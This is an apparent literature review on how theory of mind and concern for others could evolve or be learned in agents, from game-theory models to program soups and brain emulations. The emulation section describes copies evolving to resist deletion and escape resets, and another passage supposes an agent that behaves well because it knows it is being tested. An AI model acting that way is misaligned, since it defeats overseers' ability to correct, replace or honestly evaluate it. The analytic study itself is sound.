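Researchers often divide theory of mind into levels. A level-0 agent does not consider what others are thinking. A level-1 agent predicts what a level-0 agent will do. A level-2 agent predicts what a level-1 agent will do, so it has expectations about the other agent's expectations.

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) uses the centipede game to study these levels. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to take a pot or leave it. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles each time a player leaves it. When a player takes it, that player gets 80%, the other gets 20%, and the game ends.

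| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes at step 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bob takes at step 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alice takes at step 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Bob takes at step 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nobody takes | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Suppose Alice plans to take the pot at step 3. If she is at level 0, she waits for step 3. If Bob is at level 1, he expects her to wait, which would leave him with 0.4, so he takes the pot at step 2 and gets 0.8. If Alice is at level 2, she expects Bob to reason this way and take the pot at step 2, which would leave her with 0.2. She takes it at step 1 instead and gets 0.4.

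If Bob thinks the way Alice imagines, her reasoning is correct, but they have still divided only 0.5 when they could have divided 8. If Bob would have left the pot alone, Alice has lost 1.2 by thinking ahead.

### When is it worth thinking about others?

An agent born with the right habit does as well as one that works out the right move. In Dale Stahl's 1993 evolutionary model, smarter players had no advantage over players who merely happened to act correctly. If thinking also uses resources, selection should favour the habit.

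Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that learning what others want has a clear advantage in new situations, where habits fail. Suppose one player goes left or right and then another does the same, so that there are four possible endings. In each round, each ending gets a random outcome from a list, and new outcomes are added to the list from time to time. With ten outcomes on the list, an agent that learns each game separately has 10,000 possible games to learn. If it instead learns, by watching, which outcome in each pair the other player prefers, it has only 45 preferences to learn, and can then predict that player's choices in games it has never seen.

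Robalino and Robson proved that agents that learn other players' preferences and respond optimally eventually take over, even if this ability carries a small disadvantage, provided that new outcomes appear at an intermediate rate. In this example, the number of rounds between new outcomes must grow faster than the length of the list of outcomes but more slowly than its cube. If new outcomes appear faster, no agent can learn other players' preferences in time. If they appear more slowly, agents with no understanding of others can eventually learn most of the games one by one.

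The two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart. Robalino and Robson describe how a vervet monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and both sides scatter. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have called by accident while losing, found that the fight stopped, and kept using the call.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked how deep such reasoning should go. They had agents from level 0 to level 4 play two repeated games against each other. The first was hide-and-seek, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A level-0 seeker looks wherever the hider has hidden most often, and a level-1 hider predicts this and hides somewhere else. Deeper reasoners beat shallower ones, and selection removed the levels one at a time, starting with level 0, until only level 4 was left. But agents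 gained less against opponents several levels below them than against those just one level below, because deeper reasoners consider more possibilities, which makes their predictions less accurate.

In the second game, the players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different options, like a couple choosing between two films. Level 0 again died out, but the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no benefit. Level-1 agents whose partners reasoned more deeply than they did got the best results, whereas in a competitive game like hide-and-seek, it is dangerous to face someone who understands you better than you understand them.

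When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, a large enough share of cooperative encounters kept most of the population at the lower levels of theory of mind. This share could be smaller when agents had more rounds to learn about each other. Agents with no theory of mind survived only when each encounter lasted a single round.

Lenaerts and colleagues found a similar limit in the centipede game. They let 25 strategies compete in a population of 500. Each strategy combined one of five initial beliefs about when others would take the pot with zero to four levels of reasoning. Extra reasoning carried no penalty, but agents sometimes made mistakes. With the settings that best matched how people play, level 2 was the most common and level 4 the least common. Agents that reasoned also tended to expect others to wait longer than they did. But their reasoning led them to take the pot earlier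 than this belief alone would suggest, typically about halfway through the game.

This limit depends heavily on the details of the model. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the strength of selection and the rate of mistakes to fit human behaviour, so the match with humans is not independent confirmation. When they tried two other rules for how agents reason, levels 0 and 1 fitted best. When the pot stayed the same size, so that waiting could not benefit both players, the most successful agents mostly did no reasoning and took the pot as early as possible.

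### Learning about others in training

Agents can also learn to model each other without evolving. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys several attempts. In one, agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, succeeded more often if they acquired theory of mind. In another, agents learned to infer goals and beliefs by practising on records of their own behaviour. In a third, language models playing a cooperative text game reportedly showed signs that they could reason about beliefs about beliefs.

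Abilities develop under different conditions in training than in evolution. For the ability to understand others to evolve, agents at each step toward it must leave more copies than their competitors, apart from lucky accidents. A trainer can instead give a whole team the same reward, so an agent benefits from making itself easy to understand even if its teammates gain just as much. A trainer can also reward correct predictions directly.

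Language models could also learn about other minds from the human writing they are trained on, without any social competition. Cuzzolin reports that most researchers doubt that these models have real theory of mind, partly because small changes to a familiar test can make them fail. Some of the studies tested older models, such as LLaMA 2.

### Why mind-reading also helps exploiters

Social selection can produce mind-reading, but many kinds of social life give agents little use for it. It is useful only when partners differ from one another, agents have enough contact to learn about them, and fixed habits don't cover the situations that arise. Under these conditions, competition favours deeper reasoning than cooperation does. Conflict may even have helped humans learn to work together. Using a mathematical model, Gavrilets (2015) found in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* that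 the ability to collaborate was more likely to evolve first through fights between groups, and only later become useful for tasks like finding food.

A vervet that understood how much other vervets feared leopards could use this knowledge to save their lives or to win a fight. Understanding others is not enough to make an agent help them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Devaine and colleagues' agents defect at every level of reasoning. Whether selection could also make agents want to help is a separate question.

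Selection also affects how easy agents are to read. Being predictable helps an agent when both sides want to coordinate, but makes it easier to exploit when they don't. Cooperators therefore benefit from revealing their intentions, as long as they reveal them mainly to each other. But other agents can gain by faking any signal that identifies cooperators, unless the signal can be checked, for example by reading the signaller's code.

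## Can selection produce concern for others, or only helpful behaviour?

Selection can give an animal a behaviour or a goal. A newborn baby sucks on anything that touches the roof of its mouth, which is a behaviour. Hunger is a goal that doesn't specify any movements, so a hungry adult may cook, phone a restaurant or steal a sandwich. Helping could evolve as either. The food-sharing robots had a network that connected sensors to outputs, and they shared without any goal of feeding one another. An agent with an other-regarding preference, meaning a goal or reward that depends on what happens to other agents, could find ways to help in situations its ancestors never met.

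The difference between concern for others and helpful behaviour shows up when an agent understands others well. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that predict a partner's next move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A separate number, λ, sets how much weight an agent gives to its partner's payoff, and the remaining weight goes to its own. Better prediction did not produce cooperation when λ was 0, but agents cooperated over the long run when both had a high enough λ.

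When only one agent had this concern, the other exploited it. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points to provide 3. If it looks only one move ahead, this is worthwhile when λ, the weight it puts on its partner's payoff, is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector gives up 1 point to provide 4, so λ only has to be above 0.2. This concern therefore makes an agent more willing to help those who give nothing back than those who cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand. If it had been inherited, selection would have removed this concern from any population in which concerned agents mostly met selfish ones.

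### Goals that others can see

Economists study the evolution of goals with a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reviews the work that followed. In this method, an agent chooses according to what it wants, but its material payoff determines how many offspring it has. Selection will usually remove an agent that wants things that lower its payoff, unless wanting them changes how other agents treat it.

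Revenge is an easy example. Suppose a thief steals a cow worth 10 from a farmer, and recovering it would cost 15. A farmer who cares only about money would let the thief go, and thieves know this. Thieves avoid a farmer known to be vengeful, so he never has to spend the 15. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can work in a similar way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer partner, and benefits from this if other people can recognise the trait at least some of the time.

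Concern for others can pay for the same reason. Suppose two shopkeepers on the same street each decide how much to advertise, and each one's advertising also brings some customers to the other. If one chooses *a* and the neighbour chooses *a′*, the first earns

*a*(6 + ½*a′* − *a*)

This game is a case of the running example in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022). A selfish shopkeeper does best by setting advertising at 3 plus a quarter of the neighbour's. A shopkeeper who values the neighbour's earnings a third as much as their own sets advertising at 3 plus a third of the neighbour's. Two selfish shopkeepers therefore choose 4 and earn 16 each, while two caring ones choose 4.5 and earn 16.88 each.

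| | If preferences are visible | If preferences are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One carer among selfish shopkeepers | The carer earns 16.07, the others 16 | The carer earns 15.89, the others 16 |
| One selfish shopkeeper among carers | The selfish one earns 16.74, the others 16.88 | The selfish one earns 17.02, the others 16.88 |

When preferences are visible, a selfish neighbour knows that the carer will advertise more, and responds by advertising a little more too. The carer gains more from that extra advertising than it gives up. The neighbour gains even more, but most selfish shopkeepers meet each other and earn only 16, so carers spread. Once everyone cares, a selfish newcomer earns less than the rest because its neighbours advertise less.

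An agent whose concern for its neighbour raises its own fitness is not an altruist in the evolutionary sense, but it may still be one in the psychological sense, because it wants its neighbour to do well. Selection can produce this concern because it raises fitness, even though the fitness benefit is not the agent's reason for caring.

The same process can produce spite. Suppose two crews fish the same lake, and each one's catch reduces the other's. With −1 in place of ½ in the formula, two selfish crews earn 4 each. A crew known to value the other's losses a third as much as its own gains will fish harder, so a selfish rival holds back, and the spiteful crew earns 4.32. Spite spreads until every crew is spiteful and earns 3.38. In general, if κ is the number in place of ½ and agents always choose the best action for their own preferences, the only stable weight on the other's payoff is κ/(2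 − κ). This weight is positive, meaning concern evolves, when agents' efforts benefit each other, and negative, meaning spite evolves, when their efforts harm each other.

According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), purely selfish agents can also lose when they learn while playing the same partner repeatedly, and the goals that matter there are fairness and the pair's joint payoff. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when agents choose their partners, selfish agents do not prevail in some games, and agents that maximise the joint payoff do not prevail in others.

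### Goals that others cannot see

When preferences are hidden, the shopkeepers' results reverse. Selfish neighbours advertise 4 regardless of who is next door, so a carer gives something up and gets nothing in return. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved a general version of this in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowing agents to have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. If partners cannot observe preferences, no agent in a stable population can raise its own material payoff by acting differently, so the population behaves as selfish agents could. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, everyone defects. If partners can observe preferences perfectly, a stable population must be efficient, meaning that it wastes none of the available payoff.

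Real preferences are partly visible, and selfish agents benefit from imitating the signs of caring. Frank recognised this problem, and later economists suggested that it could lead to an endless cycle in which mimics make one signal useless and carers evolve another. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences.

Even a signal that nobody can fake may not protect people who care about others. Ao and Wu model people who let AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma for them, where everyone can see whether a person's AI is able to defect. Some people are selfish, while others prefer to cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. When there are too few of these conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates without AI, and both groups earn the same. An AI that can only cooperate lets conditional cooperators trust each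 other again, but selfish people exploit whoever uses it, so the cooperative group shrinks until nobody wants such an AI. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is able to defect, a better outcome is possible, in which both groups use the restricted AI and selection against conditional cooperators stops.

Preferences that others cannot observe can evolve away from selfishness if agents tend to meet others with the same preferences. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that selection then favours a mixture of two goals, which are to maximise one's own payoff and to do whatever would give the best payoff if everyone did it. The degree of assortment determines the weight on the second goal. Suppose that helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 3, so that each agent would gain 2 if everyone helped. An agent that puts weight *k* on the second goal and 1 − *k*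 on the first helps if 2*k* > 1 − *k*, so *k* must exceed one third. If helping instead takes *c* and gives *b*, the condition is *kb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *k* in place of relatedness.

An agent with the second goal, which Alger and Weibull call morality, follows a principle by asking "what if everyone did this?" It may do so without caring what happens to anyone in particular, so this morality is not the same as concern for the partner.

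In Grund, Waloszek and Helbing's *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), agents can inherit concern for others. They live on a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent inherits a "friendliness" between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives to its neighbours' average payoff, but only its own payoff affects its reproduction. All agents start out completely selfish, and most mutations make offspring less friendly than their parents.

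When offspring moved to random places, the population stayed selfish. When they settled next to their parents, friendliness rose suddenly, within a few generations. With the payoffs in the main simulations, an agent cooperates unconditionally if its friendliness is above about 0.48. Between about 0.05 and 0.48, it cooperates only if enough of its neighbours did so in the previous round. A group of slightly friendly agents may therefore all defect until one very friendly agent is born among them, after which its neighbours begin to cooperate, and then their neighbours do too. Grund and colleagues present the model as an alternative to explanations based on kin or group selection. But agents whose offspring settle next to them have relatives as neighbours, so kin selection is probably part of the reason friendliness evolves in the model.

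### A goal or a set of habits?

In most of these models, agents have goals and choose the action that best serves them. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked what happens if agents can also inherit a fixed action. A shopkeeper who always advertises 4.5, whatever the neighbour is like, earns 16.88 among carers, the same as the carers do, so selection doesn't favour the carers. If working out the best response takes time or energy, selection favours the fixed action. But when nobody responds to anyone else, advertising 4.5 doesn't lead the neighbour to advertise more, so the population drifts back to 4, the level selfish shopkeepers would have chosen.

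Concern can return if agents face many different situations. An agent that relies on habits needs a separate habit for each game, whereas a single goal covers every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations and penalized strategies for each setting that applied to only one game. When the penalty was large enough, the populations settled on agents that pursued a goal that took other agents' payoffs into account. Whether that goal was altruistic or spiteful depended on the mix of games.

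DiGiovanni and colleagues also use the penalty to answer an objection based on the work of Dekel and colleagues. Two shopkeepers who each chose 6 would earn 18, so a population of carers that earns 16.88 is not efficient. Mutants that recognised one another could choose 6 together and otherwise behave like everyone else, and they would take over. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a strategy with two ways of behaving is more complicated than one that always does the same thing, and the penalty for this extra complexity can keep such mutants out.

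Their argument resembles Robalino and Robson's explanation of why learning what others want is beneficial. In both, variety makes a general ability more useful than a list of responses. Their argument still relies on agents knowing each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that agents could learn these over repeated games, but acknowledge that agents often have reasons to mislead each other.

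### Evolving rewards for agents that learn

An agent that learns can inherit something that makes the right behaviour rewarding, rather than the behaviour itself. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried this with neural networks in two simple video games, each played by five agents at a time.

In Cleanup, an agent earns a point for every apple it picks. Waste gradually fills a nearby water supply, and apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean the water, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so if a group quickly picks every apple, no more will grow.

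Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned from rewards during play, and a much smaller reward network. The reward network took a running record of the points each of the five players had recently earned and turned it into a bonus or penalty added to the agent's own points. If it rewarded the agent when other players collected apples, the agent could learn to clean. The reward networks evolved, while the policy networks both learned and were selected for copying.

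| How the agents were set up | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward networks | 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, for the whole group |
| Own reward network, random groups | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| No reward networks, grouped by cooperativeness | The same as without grouping |
| Own reward network, grouped by cooperativeness | Very high scores |
| One reward network for the whole group, random groups | About as high |

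In Harvest, a group scores 400 if everyone picks as fast as possible. Reward networks that belonged to individuals tended to evolve to be selfish in random groups. Theory predicts this, because an agent that cleans provides apples for four competitors and has less time to pick its own.

In the last setup, all five players had the same reward network. Selection copied reward networks according to the group's total points, but still copied policy networks according to each agent's own points. Wang and colleagues evolved the two separately so that a reward network had to work with many different policies, not just one. The arrangement also used learning for short-term effects and selection for long-term ones. An agent learns mainly from what follows soon after its actions, so picking an apple now is rewarding even if the orchard is bare ten minutes later. The group's total points also reflect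 the later loss, so selection on that total can build the long-term effect into the rewards from which each agent learns.

The evolved networks suggest that the two games required different kinds of concern. In Cleanup, agents only needed to value other players' rewards. In Harvest, the network's two internal units evolved large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from taking too much.

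So selection can produce a reward that depends on how others are doing, which economists call an other-regarding preference. But Wang and colleagues achieved this in random groups only by giving all five players the same reward function and selecting that function for the group's success. They also gave every agent accurate information about the others' points. Floreano's team got similar results with clones and team selection. Both methods worked because they largely removed the conflict of interest between agents.

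Rewarding an agent for others' success does not guarantee that it will want them to succeed. It may learn to clean whenever the water looks dirty, without representing the players who benefit. Such an agent would keep cleaning even if the apples later became poisonous, whereas an agent that cared about the other players would stop.

### Guilt and fair judgement

Selection might also favour particular emotions, or at least their effects on behaviour. *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* in Science News describes simulations of guilt that Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues published in 2025. In them, 900 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, using six strategies that differed in how readily agents defected and how they responded to guilt. A guilty agent gave up points after defecting until it cooperated again. Agents could copy their neighbours' strategies, and were more likely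 to copy neighbours with higher scores.

In simulations of guilt, agents could deduct points from themselves after defecting, which should put them at a disadvantage against agents that did not. The most successful guilty strategy avoided being exploited by guiltless partners because it deducted points only if it had information that its partner also did so after defecting. In many of the simulations, this strategy became dominant and most interactions became cooperative, especially when the deduction was small and agents interacted only with their neighbours.

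The simulations started with guilt already present, so they do not show how it might first appear. They also depend on agents being able to tell whether a partner has really lost points. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has studied the evolution of guilt, points out that a chatbot can say sorry without giving anything up. Guilt in these agents is only a deduction from their score. It makes them behave as remorse might, but they have no information about harm to anyone that they could be sorry about.

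Taking another's point of view can also evolve without any concern for them. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because she has seen him cheat, but Carol hasn't seen this and thinks well of Bob. If Carol judges Alice by her own opinion of Bob, she will think badly of Alice and refuse to help her. Others who think well of Alice will then condemn Carol, and cooperation breaks down although neither Alice nor Carol meant to cheat. If Carol instead considers what Alice believed about Bob, she will see that the refusal was justified. In evolutionary models where opinions are private, this perspective-taking tends to increase cooperation, and it can spread as agents copy those who do well. Researchers call it empathy, but it is closer to theory of mind, since Carol can judge Alice fairly without caring whether Alice is happy.

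### Could empathy come free with learning?

Concern might also arise without selection for it. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that it is a side effect of how mammals' brains learn. An animal has only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but must evaluate many situations it has never experienced. So it learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's description of it.

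A brain's description of "I am in pain" probably has a lot in common with its description of "she is in pain", because keeping entirely separate concepts for itself and others would require at least twice the storage and twice the experience. A reward model that has learned to score the first badly may therefore score the second badly too. If so, the animal will want the other's pain to stop, even though its basic rewards are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar guess about why people wince at a stranger's injured toe, but they present the effect as an accident of human history, whereas Millidge expects it in any agent that learns this way.

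If Millidge is right, empathy should be strongest towards those most like oneself, and nearly all mammals should show some. People find it easier to empathise with species closely related to us. Rats will refuse to press a lever for food if pressing it also gives another rat a painful shock. Evolution and culture can strengthen this basic response or suppress it. When researchers recorded the brain activity of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, both groups at first responded to suffering on either side, but the response to the other side's suffering then faded.

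In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes (2024) replies that learning would soon remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, and a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time. One bite corrects the mistake, and adults' feelings about one food don't affect their feelings about the other. Watching a friend eat tofu is even easier to distinguish from eating it, because the watcher tastes nothing and stays hungry. Each time the reward model predicts a reward from someone else's meal, no reward follows, and the model changes. Byrnes thinks this sort of empathy might last for a moment in early childhood.

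People do go on feeling for others, and Byrnes concludes that evolution must have added something that prevents learning from correcting this. A reflex could survive without that addition. If a sudden movement means a blow to the stomach one time in fifty, it is worth tensing up every time, so people may keep flinching when they see someone else punched. But this does not explain why people give up money, comfort or their lives for others, since we would expect learning to correct mistakes that cause such large losses.

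In the comments on his essay, Millidge accepted much of this. He agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and suggested that the brain might check whether it is responding to a friend or an enemy and then supply its own reward or punishment. He and Byrnes therefore disagree less than it first appears. Millidge thinks that overlap between self and other gives evolution a convenient starting point, and Byrnes thinks it may be one ingredient of an evolved mechanism. Neither gives a reason to expect lasting concern for others in an artificial agent unless selection or a designer preserves it.

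Learning should not remove concern for other people if their happiness really does predict one's own rewards. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, tested this in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. When participants' winnings were linked to another person's mental states, they came to value that person's happiness. The effect continued after the rewards stopped, according to USC Dornsife, the researchers' own college. This is evidence that learning can create concern, at least in people, who may already have evolved to learn it easily. An online experiment cannot show whether such concern would last for years. Byrnes doubts that it would without an evolved drive, and notes that adolescents often care little about their parents' happiness while still depending on them.

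Research on artificial agents has mostly used overlap between self and other for prediction. In Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan's *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a program used what it had learned from pursuing its own goal in a small grid world to infer another agent's goal. It could then imitate that agent, even with a randomly moving decoy nearby. The paper leaves it to later work to make the program act on the other agent's goals as well as its own.

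### Does helping persist when it becomes expensive?

A simple robot can't explain why it helps, and a more capable agent might not answer truthfully. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose a test based on behaviour. Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves, while someone who cares about the charity will put up with longer shifts. Similarly, as helping requires more sacrifice, an agent that helps for moral reasons should cut back more slowly than one that helps for other reasons.

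The researchers tested this with two simulated agents that ate fruit. The tall agent could reach and digest all the fruit. The short one could digest only yellow fruit, could not reach fruit on trees, and often failed to pick it even from shrubs. To help, the tall agent had to pick a yellow fruit that the short one had tried and failed to get, then drop it for the short one to eat. The researchers could put a desert between the red and yellow fruit, so that helping required a longer journey with nothing to eat on the way.

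During training, the tall agent lost reward whenever it had recently eaten more than its partner. Mao and colleagues trained three versions, with the penalty set at 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 times the difference. They then froze the networks' weights and tested the agents on deserts up to 20 squares wide, compared with a maximum of 15 in training. As the desert grew, the agent with the largest penalty kept helping the most, and the one with the middle penalty helped less. The agent with the smallest penalty stopped helping altogether when the journey got longer.

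The test's ranking of the agents therefore matched how much concern their designers had given them. But Mao and colleagues caution that they can't yet draw conclusions about moral motives, because an agent that persists in everything it does, whatever the sacrifice, would also pass. Ruling this out would require showing that the same agent gives up morally neutral activities when they demand a greater sacrifice, and they did not run that comparison. They suspect that if the short agent were removed, the tall one would behave in much the same way.

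Even an agent that passed both parts could have the wrong motive. The tall agent's training penalised it for being ahead, and it could avoid that penalty by feeding its partner or by eating less itself. An agent might also keep helping because it expects a large favour in return, or because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Requiring a larger sacrifice measures how strongly an agent is motivated, but not what it is trying to achieve.

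A more revealing test would change the effects of helping. A tall agent that cared about the short agent's welfare should stop bringing fruit once the short agent had eaten enough, and should take yellow fruit away if it began to make the short agent ill. An agent that had only learned to deliver yellow fruit would do neither. In very small networks, researchers can also inspect the weights directly, as Wang and colleagues did with their reward networks. In larger networks, they would have to find out whether anything represents the other agent's welfare, and whether the agent's choices depend on that representation.

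## What changes when the agents share one computer?

Sharing a computer changes who gains from helping. Programs on the same computer can affect each other in ways that animals and robots cannot. A program may be able to run another program's code, or read that code before deciding how to treat the other program. Anyone with access can copy a program exactly, and every copy needs some of the same memory and processor time.

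### Parasites in shared memory

The biologist Thomas Ray built an early world of this kind, called Tierra, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Its memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. A program could write only to its own block of memory and to the block where it was building an offspring, but it could read and run any other program's code. The system gave each program a short turn on the processor. When memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Random errors altered some copies. The system did not score the programs.

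Ray started with one handwritten program of 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size, and called a routine that copied its instructions into the block one at a time. About 375 such programs soon filled the shared memory.

Parasites usually appeared early in a run. The programs marked places in their code with short patterns, and a single altered bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. When the offspring tried to call the routine, the system searched the surrounding memory for the right pattern and found it in a neighbour, whose routine the offspring then used to copy itself. This did the neighbour no direct harm, but the parasite was smaller and so had an advantage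 in competing for memory. Once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so they died off and the hosts recovered.

Some hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Then "hyper-parasites" evolved, which were programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of close relatives.

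Among these relatives, Ray found programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Such a program found its own beginning by jumping to a pattern at the end of its neighbour's code, from which execution ran on into its own. Sharing patterns helped make these "social" programs 24% smaller than the original ancestor. Cheats of only 27 instructions then appeared between them in memory and captured execution as it passed.

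This cooperation was not altruism, because the neighbour gave up almost nothing. Execution passed through the end of its code without running any instruction that mattered. Ray attributes the cooperation to high relatedness, but relatedness may have been important only because it ensured that the neighbour had the right pattern.

The outcome also depended on what the system permitted. Tierra's parasites could use other programs' code but not destroy it. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) let programs overwrite each other, and started without any ancestor, from a soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. In each round, the researchers joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet in 40% of the runs, programs that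 spread by writing themselves over their partners took over within 16,000 rounds.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier work, revised this conclusion using a test that detects a self-copier before it spreads. The soup produced its first self-copier after an average of about 5 million tested programs. Drawing programs at random, with instructions making up half of the bytes, produced one after about 450,000. Programs therefore had to interact for self-copiers to spread, but not for the first one to appear.

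These soups show that competition between programs can begin without a designed ancestor, though not in every language. In one language with a single instruction, no self-copiers appeared even after billions of steps, although handwritten ones spread readily. Where self-copiers did spread, they harmed their partners. Shared memory by itself therefore gives little reason to expect altruism and many opportunities for exploitation.

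### Are copies like an insect colony?

Exact copies are as closely related as agents can be, so selection can favour any sacrifice that helps the other copies more than it harms the one making it. This holds only if the copies compete with something other than each other.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what would happen if copies of one program competed with copies of others. The programs are emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. People work much better when rested and interested, so an emulation's owner could save it in its most productive state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. The owner could also test a teaching method or a software change on thousands of copies, then delete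 all but the best.

Both practices work best with emulations that accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), a talk abstract, extends the idea to intelligent programs in general and compares them with social insects.

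In a competitive market, people would keep copying emulations until an emulation's wages barely paid for the computer it ran on. A slightly more productive lineage could then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that resisted deletion would no longer earn enough to keep running. Some might accept deletion because they regarded a copy made the night before as themselves, and so saw being deleted as like forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts dying for a country. Either way, a deleted copy leaves no copies of its own while its lineage leaves more, which makes it an altruist in the evolutionary sense, like a sterile ant.

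However, selection also acts on differences among the copies, which arise as they learn and as people edit them. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 copies, and a change in one leads it to avoid deletion and double its numbers every day. If the rest do not multiply, after ten days the altered copy has 1,024 descendants, which outnumber the 999 unaltered copies. The descendants may still share nearly all of their code with the others, but that similarity does not protect self-sacrifice if some copies lack the trait. Animals' bodies have the same problem with cancer, even though almost all of a body's cells carry the same genes.

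Shulman proposes deleting every working copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved one. This removes any change in values before it can accumulate, as long as no variant escapes the reset, but it also prevents the lineage from improving. Shulman expects intense competition to push lineages into adopting changes that raise output, even if those changes also increase the risk of insanity or altered values. A lineage that never changes may therefore stay loyal but be outcompeted by lineages that adopt such changes.

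Nobody has built such an emulation, and the argument assumes that governments do not restrict the market. Shulman thinks a country that restricted it might fall behind its rivals. The general point applies whenever lineages of copies compete and those whose members sacrifice themselves leave more copies, even if no brains or wages are involved.

Copies can also share bad luck. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage in which every copy must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it chooses the task, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of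 its copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though the average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. Selection can therefore favour lineages in which some copies choose the action that is less likely to let them reproduce.

Brennan and colleagues note that in a 2026 evaluation, AI agents sharing a system sometimes helped others without benefiting themselves, although this does not show how the behaviour arose.

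### Reading the other program

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player a higher score whatever the other player does. This is no longer true if the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

The usual payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. If two people each submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other person's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable without repeated meetings, reputation or concern for the other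 player.

A program like this can spread even when it is rare. It defects against programs that always defect and earns 1, as they do. When two copies of it meet, they earn 3 each. A lone tit-for-tat player, by contrast, loses out in its first round against every defector.

Readable code doesn't guarantee a fair bargain, however. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others can't stop it from getting, which is 1 here. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 40% of the time. The first would average 1.2 and the second 4.2, and if either player submitted a different program, the other's program would punish it by defecting.

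The bigger weakness is that two of these programs won't cooperate if their texts differ by even one space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. In an evolving population, any mutation would expel its carrier from the clique, even if it didn't change the program's behavior.

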